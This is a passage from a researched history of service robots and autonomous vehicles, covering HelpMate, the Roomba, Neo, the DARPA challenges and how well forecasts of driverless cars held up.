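The robot detected obstacles with sonar and a second vision system, which NASA, one of the project's funders, describes in a 2003 article. Two infrared lamps, 6 and 18 inches above the floor, sent out flat sheets of light. When a sheet hit an object, it left a bright line in the camera's picture. The program used the line's position to calculate how far away the object was, up to about eight feet, and steered the robot around it. This took far less computing than Moravec's method for the Stanford Cart. A later model replaced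 the lamps and camera with a laser scanner that covered 180 degrees instead of 60.

John Evans, who developed HelpMate with Engelberger, thought their first service robots had about the computing power of the simpler insects. That was enough for a hospital, where floors are level, doors are wide and walls don't move. HelpMate also left the difficult handling to people. According to Relias Media's *Automatic couriers revolutionize material transport at U.S. hospitals*, it brought meals to the ward and waited for someone to take them out.

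### What became of HelpMate

The US government paid for some of HelpMate's navigation technology. Its review of the project, *HelpMate Robotics, Inc*, reports that about 150 of the robots were in about 100 American and Canadian hospitals by the late 1990s. A HelpMate cost about $110,000, but most hospitals rented theirs for $4 to $6 an hour. One pharmacy director reported saving around $10,000 a year per robot after rent.

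HelpMate's results were respectable for an autonomous robot working among patients and visitors. They proved that the technology worked, but not that many hospitals would pay for it. The United States alone had roughly 6,000 hospitals, and in 2004 The Vindicator's *In routine tasks, automated couriers deliver* estimated that they had a total of between 70 and 120 courier robots of all makes.

The company, by then called HelpMate Robotics, raised $6 million by selling shares in 1996, but a second share sale fell through and it ran short of cash the next year. According to the *Schedule 14A Information* it sent to shareholders in December 1999, the company announced in October 1998 that its payroll firm had defrauded it, leaving it with a possible bill of $1 million for unpaid taxes. Three banks then refused it credit. By the time it settled with the tax authorities for about $100,000, it was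 negotiating a sale.

Engelberger asked Pyxis, a maker of dispensing machines for hospitals, to invest in HelpMate Robotics and distribute its robots. Pyxis preferred to buy the business and agreed to pay $12.5 million. Without the sale, HelpMate expected to run out of money in January 2000. The fraud made the company's finances worse, but the cash shortage had started a year before anyone discovered the fraud.

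Pyxis continued to sell HelpMates, and other companies have since released their own courier robots. One current model, Moxi, has an arm, and The Robot Report lists 23 American health systems among its maker's partners.

### A servant for the price of a Mercedes

Engelberger saw HelpMate as the prototype for a home robot. In a 1985 book chapter, he wrote that the technology for a household servant could be ready before the end of the 1980s. By October 1988 he was promising one by 1991, after about 30 months of development. He named it Isaac, after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, and described it to the Los Angeles Times as a "two-armed, mobile, sensate robot". It would cook, clean the bathroom, cut the grass, shovel snow and repair the refrigerator. It would cost about $50,000 in 1991, when it would compete with a second Mercedes, and by 1997 it would compete with a Volkswagen.

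Maytag, Johnson Wax, Electrolux, Du Pont, Emhart and 3M had paid for a study of the idea. Engelberger explained that the companies wanted to know how robots would affect their business. The study did not commit any of them to paying for a product.

Like Fredkin, Engelberger planned to adapt the house to the robot. At first, customers would get Isaac by buying a new home with a robot "pantry" and other special equipment, which ruled out most people who were happy where they lived. For his market research, he asked people how much a built-in, 24-hour servant would be worth to them in a new home. Company presidents said $42,000 on average, manufacturing engineers $39,000 and retired couples $47,000. All three averages were below the planned price, even though respondents presumably assumed that the robot would work properly.

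No such robot had gone on sale by 1991 or by 1997. In 1995 NASA gave Engelberger's company money to develop a "two-armed, mobile, sensate research-robot" for jobs in orbit. He had described Isaac in almost the same terms seven years earlier. The company still hoped to make a robot that would help elderly people at home. According to the government's review, this robot would need highly functional arms, better vision, more sophisticated programming and some speech recognition.

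At a robotics conference in May 2005, Engelberger said he was "surprised and disappointed" that household robots had not arrived. He had been unable to find financing for his care robot, although Network World noted that venture capitalists had been eager to fund computer companies.

Investors had good reasons to hesitate. Engelberger's armless courier cost more than twice what he had forecast for a two-armed servant, and his company had nearly gone bankrupt selling it. Every robot also needed motors, sensors and repairs, whereas software companies could copy a program for almost nothing. More money might have produced a better prototype, but Honda spent far more on ASIMO than Engelberger ever had and did not get a household servant either. Engelberger's forecasts were too optimistic about the technology as well as the funding.

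### Cleaning without a map

iRobot, which Rodney Brooks founded with two colleagues from MIT in 1990, launched the Roomba in 2002 for about $200. It was much less ambitious than the vacuum Moravec had described three years earlier. The first Roomba drove outwards in a spiral until its bumper hit something, then turned and set off in a new direction. Sometimes it followed a wall. Sensors underneath stopped it at the top of the stairs. It kept no record of where it had been.

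Evans (2003), in *AI and robotics*, called the Roomba one of the first commercial successes of Brooks's approach to robots. In the 1980s Brooks had proposed building robot "insects" that react directly to sensor readings. These robots do not need a detailed model of their surroundings, so they can run on a cheap processor.

A cleaning robot can cover most of a room by moving at random. Suppose it clears a strip 17 centimetres wide at 30 centimetres a second, or about three square metres a minute. In seven minutes it covers an area equal to that of a 20-square-metre room, but because it crosses its own path, completely random movement leaves about 37 percent of the floor untouched. That share falls to 14 percent after 14 minutes and about 5 percent after 20. A map would save time and battery power, but these matter less when nobody is waiting for the robot to finish.

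Electrolux, one of the six companies that had paid for Engelberger's study, was selling a more sophisticated vacuum called the Trilobite, which navigated by ultrasound. At $1,800, it attracted few buyers.

At $200, the Roomba was cheap enough to buy out of curiosity, and it only had to save its owner some vacuuming. Its mistakes did little harm. If it got stuck under the sofa, someone pulled it out. A general-purpose robot servant has to handle objects that it can break, and every extra chore requires more hardware and programming. Buyers would also expect a machine that costs as much as a Mercedes to do nearly everything a human servant does.

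Engelberger was unimpressed by the Roomba. He joked that people bought one for their mother-in-law, had a few drinks and some laughs, and put it "away in the closet". But iRobot went on to sell more than 50 million consumer robots, according to Bondoro's *iRobot*, which is far too many to have been bought only as joke gifts. Some Roombas surely did end up in closets, though sales figures can't show how many.

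In 2003 Evans used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power to predict that desktop computers would match the human brain around 2020, and wrote that "intelligent robots become a certainty by then". He gave the estimate in the wrong units, making it a million times too large, but he made the same mistake with the supercomputers he compared it with, so his date was unaffected. "Intelligent" is vague, but if it means more than a robot vacuum's ability to map a home, he was too optimistic.

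At the 2005 conference, Greg Doherty of the tractor company John Deere said it would be decades before robots had voice recognition, obstacle avoidance, real-time models of their surroundings or the ability to manipulate objects. In trials, Deere's robot lawn mower had treated tall grass as a brick wall. Doherty has so far been right about manipulating objects, but he was too pessimistic about the other three. Millions of people were talking to smart speakers by 2016, and ordinary robot vacuums were soon mapping rooms and avoiding shoes.

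### Gates and a robot in every home

In *A Robot in Every Home*, a January 2007 article for *Scientific American*, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates compared robotics with the personal computer industry of the mid-1970s. Gates (2007) expected only a few home robots to look like the humanoids of science fiction. More of them would be "mobile peripheral devices" that each performed a specific household task. Owners would be able to control them from work over the internet, and other robots would help care for elderly and disabled people.

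Gates gave no date, so his forecast can't be judged on timing. He was right about the form of the machines, though he was partly describing what he could already see, since the Roomba had been on sale for more than four years. He also thought that people "probably will not even call them robots", a remark that Exact Editions' *magazine making news* considered a truer summary than the article's title. People still call robot vacuums robots, and most homes in the world don't have one.

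### The failure of iRobot

iRobot did not keep the market it had helped to create. At its peak it had more than 80 percent of world sales, according to Jiemian's *iRobot files for Chapter 11 as Chinese contract manufacturer takes control*. Chinese companies such as Roborock and Narwal then brought out vacuums that navigated by lidar, which measures distances with a laser, while iRobot's mapping models relied on cameras. By then customers expected the map that the first Roomba had done without. A planned merger with Amazon also fell through.

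On 14 December 2025, iRobot filed for bankruptcy. Its main manufacturer, the Chinese company Picea, took over all the shares in exchange for debts, and the old shareholders got nothing. ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation* dates the takeover to 23 January 2026. Liebergall's *Roomba bites the dust* (2025) reported that iRobot still had 42 percent of the American market when it failed, so its bankruptcy does not show that people had stopped wanting robot vacuums.

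### Sales of service robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association, counted almost 34.2 million consumer service robots sold worldwide in 2025, or about one for every 65 households. Sales were 37 percent higher than the year before, and most of the robots were household machines. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reprints the announcement.

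The growth rate is less reliable than it looks. It implies sales of about 25 million in 2024, but the IFR's announcement from a year earlier, *service robots see global growth boom*, gave "close to 20 million". The IFR surveys a different group of companies each year, does not scale up its results to cover the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing its reports.

Companies and institutions bought almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half moved goods, as HelpMate did, though the category also includes robots in warehouses and factories. Engelberger was right that robots would leave the production line for service jobs, but delivery has been a much easier business than housework. The IFR also counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids, mostly for specialised uses and often with a person controlling them remotely.

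### Neo and its operators

Companies are again offering general home robots. The best known is Neo, a soft-covered humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and the first deliveries to American homes are due by the end of 2026 (Mielnik, 2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In early November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described it as "upcoming".

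Neo's body is a big improvement on those of earlier humanoids. According to the manufacturer's figures in Mchunu's *1X NEO Review (2026)*, Neo is 168 centimetres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and runs for around four hours, about eight times as long as the first ASIMO. Its hands can sense touch and control their grip, but *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) points out that Neo still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

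1X has said that Neo can do simple things by itself, such as opening a door, fetching an object or turning off the lights. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot and sees inside the house through its cameras. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried Neo in October 2025, a person in a virtual reality headset controlled everything it did, and the robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

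Some 1X employees took home Neo heads with factory defects and used them to control household devices. In one video, someone asks a head on a shelf to pick a film, and it starts *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. Koetsier suggests that the robot's "brain" might prove at least as useful as its hands and feet. But a smart speaker can do much the same for far less than Neo's $20,000 price, and a head alone can't do physical chores such as laundry.

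Viewers often can't tell from a company's videos whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers in October. Three, all from the American company Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One was partly labelled and five gave no indication. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check.

Neo is much cheaper than the household robots that Fredkin and Engelberger imagined, once inflation is taken into account.

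| Robot | Price at the time | Approximate price in 2026 dollars | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fredkin's household robot, 1975 | $25,000 | $150,000 | Never built |
| Engelberger's servant, 1988 plan | $50,000 | $140,000 | Never sold |
| HelpMate, late 1990s | $110,000 | $230,000 | About 150 placed, mostly rented |
| Roomba, 2005 | $150–250 | $250–425 | 1.2 million by May 2005 |
| Neo, 2026 | $20,000 | $20,000 | On order |

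Both men overestimated the cost of a robot's body and underestimated how hard it would be to make the robot work on its own. For now, 1X uses human operators for some of the work Neo can't do alone, but it can't afford to do so for long. If an operator costs $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription pays for about 33 hours, or little more than an hour a day, with nothing left for the robot. The operators' sessions also give 1X examples for training Neo, and the subscription makes business sense only if that training soon makes most of the sessions unnecessary.

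## The DARPA Grand and Urban Challenges

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, the United States Congress set a goal for the armed forces to field "unmanned remotely controlled technology" so that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles" would be unmanned. Vehicles driven by remote operators would have met this goal. The wording comes from DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), where the agency gave the goal as a reason for holding a race between driverless vehicles.

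The armed forces missed the goal by a wide margin. As the deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, the Army's head of acquisition, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army did find unmanned ground vehicles useful for a few jobs, such as neutralising roadside bombs, but these were mostly small, remotely controlled machines like PackBot, which can hardly be called combat vehicles. Among larger vehicles, DARPA (2014) cited an unmanned truck called TerraMax and other projects for the Marine Corps, but these were still in development. American tanks and troop carriers still have crews in 2026, and the Army halted its main programme for a robotic combat vehicle in 2025.

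As a prediction, the goal was therefore too optimistic by at least 11 years. It was more useful as a target, because it helped lead DARPA to hold three contests that changed what engineers thought driverless vehicles could do.

DARPA wanted autonomous vehicles, which was more than Congress had asked for. It told Congress that only a few research groups were working on them and that the groups' vehicles were often very slow. The groups assumed that faster computers would speed the vehicles up later. DARPA wanted vehicles that averaged at least 15 to 20 miles an hour over a useful distance, and it wanted new people to work on them.

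### Long drives with a person at the wheel

Computers had already driven cars long distances on motorways. In October 1994 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his partners showed cars driving themselves at up to 130 kilometres an hour in three-lane traffic near Paris. In November 1995 one of his cars travelled from Munich to Odense in Denmark, reaching 180 kilometres an hour on an empty stretch and making more than 400 lane changes by itself, according to *T.2 Autonomous Ground Vehicles; external sites*. The computer controlled steering and speed for more than 1,600 kilometres, about 95 percent of the trip. A person sat at the wheel throughout and drove the rest.

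Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, a minivan, had crossed the United States that July. Its program, RALPH, used video images to find the road ahead and decide how far to turn the wheel. Automotive IQ's *Top Five* reports that RALPH steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego, or 98 percent. The two researchers on board worked the throttle and brake all the way, according to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, though people often say that the van drove itself.

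Dean Pomerleau, one of the two researchers, later told Carnegie Mellon University that the team had expected fully autonomous driving in "10–20 years", or between 2005 and 2015. He thought this "wasn't that far off". That seems fair, since the first driverless taxi service opened to the general public in 2020, though only in part of one metropolitan area.

Motorways suit computers because they have painted lanes and no junctions or oncoming traffic. Having a person on board also makes the task much easier. Navlab 5 needed help with steering for only 52 miles, but an empty vehicle would have had to steer itself for those miles too.

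### No finishers in 2004

DARPA offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to cover 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours. Nobody could ride in the vehicle or steer it remotely, and teams could not use federal money to prepare. DARPA received 106 applications. After reviewing technical papers and holding trials on a short test course, it accepted 15 vehicles, two of which withdrew before the start on 13 March 2004.

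Of the other 13, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest, covering 7.4 miles before it left the track on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle got stuck behind a rock the size of a football. A third stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because it did not apply enough throttle. TerraMax, a 16-ton truck, kept sensing bushes beside the road and backing away from them. One vehicle got tangled in wire after less than half a mile, one rolled over on its first right-angled turn, and four failed in or just outside the starting area.

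More rugged vehicles would not have prevented most of these failures. DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically drive the whole course.

DARPA called the event a success because it had attracted people new to the subject. The next race gave this claim some support. DARPA doubled the prize and received 195 applications, 160 of them from new teams.

### Five finishers in 2005

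The second race, on 8 October 2005, covered a 132-mile desert course that started and finished in Primm. According to DARPA (2006), the route had tunnels, more than 50 turns of at least 90 degrees, more than 50 utility poles along the edge of the road, and a narrow mountain pass with a sheer drop on one side.

Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file with 2,935 points along the route, the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limits. The vehicles therefore only had to find the drivable ground within the corridor, not choose a route. They also did not have to deal with moving traffic, because when one vehicle caught up with another, officials paused the slower one so that the faster one could pass it as a stationary obstacle.

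Five of the 23 vehicles finished. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Five robots finish DARPA racecourse* (2005), Stanford's Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, ahead of two Carnegie Mellon vehicles, Sandstorm (7:04:50) and H1ghlander (7:14:00). A team from Louisiana came fourth in 7:30:16. TerraMax also finished, but it spent the night in the desert and exceeded the ten-hour limit. Of the 18 that did not finish, 16 got further than Sandstorm had in 2004.

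Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, declared that "the impossible has been achieved" (Orenstein, *Computerized Car Is Champ*, 2005). In 19 months the best distance rose about 18-fold, from 7.4 miles to 132, while the computing power that a given sum buys would have grown only threefold even if it doubled every year. This supports McCarthy's view that better programs mattered more than faster machines, though Stanley's program might have been too slow to use on the computers of 1995.

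### How Stanley found drivable ground

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser range-finders on its roof. Each laser scanned a line across the ground ahead, and these lines swept over the terrain as the car moved (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, *Stanley*, 2006). Stanley's program divided the ground into cells, much as Moravec's had. It marked a cell as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres.

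On its own, this rule could have sent Stanley off the road. If the program's estimate of the car's tilt was off by half a degree, a point 30 metres away would appear about 26 centimetres too high or too low, and flat ground would seem to have a step in it. In tests, the program marked 12.6 percent of drivable ground as obstacles.

The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between two measurements. They therefore treated each height difference as uncertain, with a variance proportional to that time, and had the program test whether the difference was likely to come from a real obstacle.

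They used human driving to choose the settings for this test. A person drove the car over clear ground, and the program used the cells the car crossed as examples of drivable terrain. It treated strips on either side as obstacles, although much of that ground was also flat. It then changed one setting at a time and kept the changes that classified the examples more accurately. On separate test data, the share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell from 12.6 percent to 0.002 percent.

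The lasers could detect obstacles only about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for 25 miles an hour. To go faster, Stanley used a camera that could often see 70 metres. The program took a patch of ground that the lasers had found to be drivable, located it in the camera's picture, and learned its colours. It then looked for connected areas of similar colour further away. Because it kept learning during the drive, it could adapt to a change from tarmac to grass in less than a second.

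The team used the camera only to control speed, because colour is an unreliable guide to where a car can drive. Grass, for example, may be perfectly drivable. If the program could not detect 40 metres of clear road, Stanley slowed to 25 miles an hour and relied on its lasers. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours and 5 minutes, almost exactly Sandstorm's time, so Stanford may have needed the camera to win the $2 million prize.

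### Traffic in 2007

Stanley could not drive in traffic. DARPA held its third contest, the Urban Challenge, in November 2007 on a course it built at a former air force base in Victorville, California. Vehicles had to obey the state's traffic rules, merge, park and cross junctions. DARPA also gave some teams research money this time, according to *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009).

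Of the 89 teams that registered, 11 reached the final. They shared the roads with one another and about 50 human-driven cars. Six finished, three of them without human intervention. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won in 4 hours, 10 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 minutes ahead of Stanford's Junior and 26 ahead of Virginia Tech's Odin.

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 53 miles, mostly streets |
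| Teams that applied or registered | 106 | 195 | 89 |
| Vehicles in the final | 15, of which 2 withdrew | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | 0 | 5, one over the time limit | 6, three with human intervention |
| Winning time | – | 6:53:58 | 4:10:20 |
| Winner's average speed | – | 19 mph | 14 mph |

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes how Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, took its turn at junctions. The program had a map of the roads and drew a small zone around each stop line, reaching three metres back along the lane. It recorded when a front bumper first entered each zone, and the first vehicle to arrive went first. If two vehicles arrived almost together, Boss gave way to the one on the right. The program watched zones instead of following individual cars because Boss's sensors sometimes lost a car for a moment or mistook one car for several.

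To cross or join moving traffic, Boss needed a long enough gap. The program calculated the time it needed to cross a lane as

time needed = time to cross + delay in the system + safe spacing

If Boss was joining the lane, the program also allowed time to get up to speed. It estimated when each approaching car would arrive by dividing the car's distance from the point where their paths met by its speed, which was set slightly high for safety. Suppose Boss needs five seconds to cross, plus one for delays and one for spacing, or seven in all. A car 80 metres away at 13 metres a second will arrive in about six seconds, so Boss waits. If the car is 120 metres away, it will arrive in about nine seconds, and Boss can go once the gap has stayed long enough for a full second.

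Boss could interpret very little of what its sensors detected. Its program classified an object as a vehicle if it was in a lane or car park and had recently moved. Boss would therefore wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while the program tried to distinguish between them.

During the qualifying rounds, it mistook a cloud of dust for an obstacle. In the final, it misjudged the direction of an oncoming vehicle, swerved, and stopped so close to a concrete barrier that it could not find a safe way out. It turned its wheels for about a minute until its estimate of its position shifted by two centimetres, which made the gap appear wide enough to drive through. Two unnecessary U-turns added about two miles to its drive. Junior repeatedly drove an extra loop, a positioning error took Odin partly off the road, and two other robots collided at very low speed without damage.

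### What the races could prove

One finisher is enough to prove that a task is possible under a contest's rules. Without a driver, Stanley crossed 132 miles of desert on a supplied route, and Boss handled junctions and moderate traffic on mapped roads. In the 1960s, SRI had proposed unmanned vehicles for hostile ground, and the 2005 race was strong evidence that such vehicles could work.

Proving that a vehicle is reliable takes much more. In 2005, DARPA chose the 23 best of 195 applicants as finalists, and 18 of them failed to finish. The Urban Challenge also left out much of what makes cities difficult to drive in. Urmson and colleagues list pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic among the problems that remained. Boss's team had tested the car on more than 250 driving situations, but warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test" and end up with a car that could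 not cope with a more varied world.

The teams had not driven nearly far enough to measure safety. Before the 2005 race, Stanley had driven itself for a little over 1,200 miles. In December 2004 a person had to intervene about once a mile, and by July 2005 about once every 20 miles. Stanley drove the last 418 miles before the qualifying event without a failure. If failures happen at random, this gives 95 percent confidence only that the average rate was below about one failure every 140 miles.

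Boss drove itself for about 1,900 miles during development. All the vehicles in the three finals together covered less than 2,000. In 2007 American drivers had roughly one fatal crash for every 80 million miles. A driverless car would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95 percent confidence that it was at least as safe by this measure. At Boss's average speed in the final, one car driving day and night would need almost 2,000 years to do this. Only the large driverless taxi fleets of the 2020s could cover that distance.

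## When the challenge veterans expected driverless cars

The day after Boss won the Urban Challenge in November 2007, Chris Urmson, the winning team's director of technology, said he wouldn't yet let the car drive his wife and children around a city. According to Computerworld's *Robocar race winner*, he expected driverless cars on the roads in 10 to 20 years, between 2017 and 2027, and thought the necessary reliability was "maybe a decade or a little further out". The first driverless taxi service for the general public opened in 2020, so his forecast was right at least for the part of one metropolitan area that the service covered.

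Most forecasters did not say what they meant by a driverless car. The term could mean a car that steers itself on the motorway while its owner watches the road, a taxi that runs in one city with nobody in the driver's seat, or a car that anybody can buy and send anywhere. Engineers have achieved the first two but not the third.

### Thrun's doubling

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, was more cautious before his victory than after it. In 2005, months before the team's car, Stanley, won the desert race, he said in NOVA's *Cars That Drive Themselves* that there would be autonomous cars "maybe 30 years from now", or around 2035. He thought the price of the sensors and computers would have to fall from $40,000 to $2,000, and said that special motorway lanes did not exist yet. In February 2007 he told CNN Money that autonomous cars "might take 20 years".

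Thrun gave his most detailed forecast at a scientific meeting that month. China Daily's *Scientists* (2007) quotes him as saying that a car could drive about 100 miles before it needed human help. He expected this to reach 1,000 miles by 2010 and up to a million by 2020. He predicted that by 2030 people would see driverless cars on the highway that were more reliable than human drivers "by orders of magnitude".

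These figures amount to doubling the distance every year, which would turn 100 miles in 2007 into 800 by 2010 and about 820,000 by 2020. Red Whittaker, who led the Carnegie Mellon teams, had likewise said in *William 'Red' Whittaker*, an article from before the 2005 race, that the technology was "doubling at least once a year". Between the two desert races, the best distance had grown much faster than that, so by 2007 yearly doubling may even have seemed conservative.

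The forecast for 2010 came true in a sense. By that October, Google's experimental cars had driven stretches of up to 1,000 miles without a person correcting them, though these were their best stretches, not their average. The forecast for 2020 was too optimistic. In California tests that year by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, safety drivers took over about once every 30,000 miles. If that distance doubled every year, Waymo was five years behind Thrun's schedule.

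Autocar's *Robot cars "here by 2030"* reports Thrun's forecast that a car would drive a million miles "before any kind of incident". This is a different standard from how often a car needs help, since a car can ask for help many times without having an accident or have one without asking.

Thrun also thought armies would use driverless vehicles before civilians did, and would have them in convoys and other dangerous settings by around 2015. But in 2020 driverless taxis were carrying the public, while army convoys still relied on human drivers.

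### Veterans who gave no date

Whittaker seems to have been more interested in what the technology would do than in when. He told Graff (2006) that automated driving already had its Wright Brothers but did not yet have its Bill Gates or Henry Ford. After the 2005 race, he predicted "technological leaps" in farming, mining, road building and even mail delivery in Carnegie Mellon Today. He was right about mining, where companies began using driverless trucks commercially in 2008. Mines suit these trucks because the owner can keep other traffic off the roads.

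While preparing for the Urban Challenge, Mike Montemerlo, Thrun's co-leader at Stanford, called predicting what other drivers would do "a hard problem", as quoted in *Car drives itself*. Norman Whitaker, who managed the race for DARPA, told Koshzow on the morning of the final that anyone who claimed to know what would happen was lying.

### General Motors and its date of 2018

General Motors (GM), which had sponsored Boss, made a bolder forecast than the engineers who built it. In January 2008 its executives said that self-driving cars could be on sale within a decade. CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reports that the company planned to test the technology by 2015 and have cars on the road around 2018. At first, owners would be able to choose a driverless mode on highways but would still drive on local streets. Larry Burns, GM's head of research, saw no technical reason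 the plan couldn't work.

GM began selling Super Cruise in 2017, a year before its forecast date for driverless cars. It steers a car on mapped motorways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver has to keep watching the road. "Driverless" surely implied more than that, though the forecast was almost exactly right if GM meant this kind of assistance. In October 2025 GM announced that in 2028, ten years after the original date, it would offer a car that let its driver look away on the motorway.

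Thrun thought GM's goal was technically attainable but wasn't confident that the cars would reach showrooms within a decade, because many countries had "very fundamental, basic regulations in the way". His doubt was justified, but the main obstacle in the United States was making the cars safe enough, which took the companies most of the intervening years. Regulation was a lesser obstacle there. In 2012 California passed a law allowing tests, and Arizona, where the first public service opened, regulated driverless cars lightly.

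### Google's first miles

Google started its car project in 2009 and hired Thrun, Urmson and Anthony Levandowski, who had entered a self-balancing motorcycle in the desert races. When Google revealed the project in October 2010, its cars had covered 140,000 miles on California's roads with a person ready to take over.

Brad Templeton, who followed the field, wrote in *Google robocar breakthrough* that the cars had reached this level "sooner than I and many others had predicted", though he still thought commercial use was years away. Fortune (2010) reported that most experts thought autonomous vehicles were at least eight years off. They were right, since the first public service began ten years later.

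Google had also solved some of the problems the Urban Challenge left out. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) reported that a video camera and new software let the cars recognise traffic signals and see pedestrians. Better equipment helped too. Urmson's 2014 paper *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a spinning laser sensor with 64 beams that took over a million distance measurements a second. Digital maps showed where other vehicles were likely to go, so the car could focus its limited computing power on those directions.

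It was therefore reasonable to think the remaining problems were ordinary engineering. Thrun had said in 2005 that once someone shows a thing is possible, "it's just a matter of time" before it is widespread. Traffic lights and pedestrians had seemed like serious obstacles in 2007, and three years later Google's cars could deal with them on most days. But a car without a driver also has to deal with rare situations, such as a police officer waving cars through a red light, and each problem the engineers solved left a larger number of rarer ones.

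Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, made the best-known forecast of the period. In September 2012 he took California's governor in one of the cars to a ceremony at Google, where the governor signed the law on testing. Chea (2012) reported in *California governor signs driverless cars bill* that the fleet had by then driven itself more than 300,000 miles and that Google had lobbied for the law. Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted Brin as saying that one could "count on one hand" the years until people would be able to experience the technology, so his forecast was for 2017 at the latest.

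From April 2017 Waymo gave rides to selected families around Phoenix, with an employee in the driver's seat. If "experience this" includes such a ride, Brin was right. But he talked about blind people and drunk people getting around by themselves, so he seems to have had in mind something closer to a driverless car that any member of the public can use. By that standard he was three years too optimistic.

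In the same talk, Brin gave good reasons for caution. The cars had gone only about 50,000 miles without a person having to intervene for safety, which he called "not good enough". The driver also had to take control at roadworks.

Levandowski's forecast was vaguer. In February 2013 he told an engineering society that Google expected to release the technology within five years, in a form "still to be determined", as TechRadar's *Google wants some form of self-driving cars on roads by 2018* reported. He also warned that nobody would have a Google car in the garage the following year. The 2017 rides arguably fulfil this forecast, but it was hard to prove wrong because it left the form open.

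### Nissan's promise for 2020

Nissan (2013) announced that it would have several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" ready by 2020, at realistic prices. It aimed to offer the technology across its whole range within two vehicle generations. Carlos Ghosn, then chief executive, reminded people that he had promised a mass-market electric car by 2010 and delivered one.

Nissan demonstrated a car that could keep to its lane, change lanes and avoid collisions on a highway without using a map. But the announcement also promised "true independence and mobility" to old and disabled people, which requires a car that needs no driver. In 2019, within the promised time, Nissan introduced a system in Japan that allowed hands-free driving on motorways. It was available on one model, depended on a detailed map, and required the driver to watch the road, so people unable to drive could not use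 it.

### Earlier dates, then later ones

Urmson predicted shorter timelines after he joined Google. In January 2015, when he ran its car project, he expected "real people" to be using the cars on public roads in two to five years. Claims Journal's *Google Expects Driverless Cars on Public Roads in 2 to 5 Years* (2015) adds that these would still be test vehicles and that he refused to give a date for driverless cars "en masse". His forecast came true in 2017.

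His more famous remark from that year is in Google's *Q&A with Chris Urmson, Head of the Self-Driving Car Project* (2015), which gives his motivation as making sure that his 11-year-old son would not get a driving licence in four and a half years. This was a target and partly a joke. By January 2020, the date it implies, nearly every teenager who wanted to travel by car still needed a licence or a human driver, because no driverless service was open to the general public.

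By 2016 Google had stopped predicting fully autonomous cars within five years and was talking about five to 30 years, depending on driving conditions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Tech On Parade in San Francisco*. Urmson left Google that year and later co-founded Aurora, a driverless vehicle company. In a 2019 interview summarised in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he said he expected a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles within five years, robot cars in a handful of cities in about five to 10 years, and everywhere in 30 to 50.

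His first two forecasts, for small-scale service, have held up very well. Waymo had several hundred cars in a few cities by 2024 and has since expanded well beyond a handful of cities. But after over a decade of work on the problem, he gave a later date for driverless cars everywhere than Thrun had seemed to expect in 2005.

### How many miles are enough

In October 2010, Ackerman wrote in *Google's Autonomous Car Takes To The Streets* that Google's cars had been in only one accident in 140,000 miles, when somebody drove into the back of one that had stopped, "proving conclusively that robots are safer drivers than humans". He may have been joking, but the claim is easy to test.

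Suppose that human drivers have one crash every *m* miles on average, and that crashes happen at random. A car exactly as safe as those drivers would have this chance of covering *n* miles without a crash:

chance of no crash = e^(−*n*/*m*)

To be 95 percent confident that the car is safer than people, testers need a run so long that a car only as safe as people would have a 5 percent chance of completing it. This requires *n* to be about three times *m*.

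A recent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, provides a value for *m*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human crash rate as 4.06 per million miles, or one crash every 246,000 miles. A car would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it beats that rate. Google's cars had driven less than a fifth of that distance. At the human rate, a person driving 140,000 miles would have an 89 percent chance of having no more than one crash, so Google's record was not unusual. The roads and the definition of a crash were different in 2010, but not by enough to make that record support the claim.

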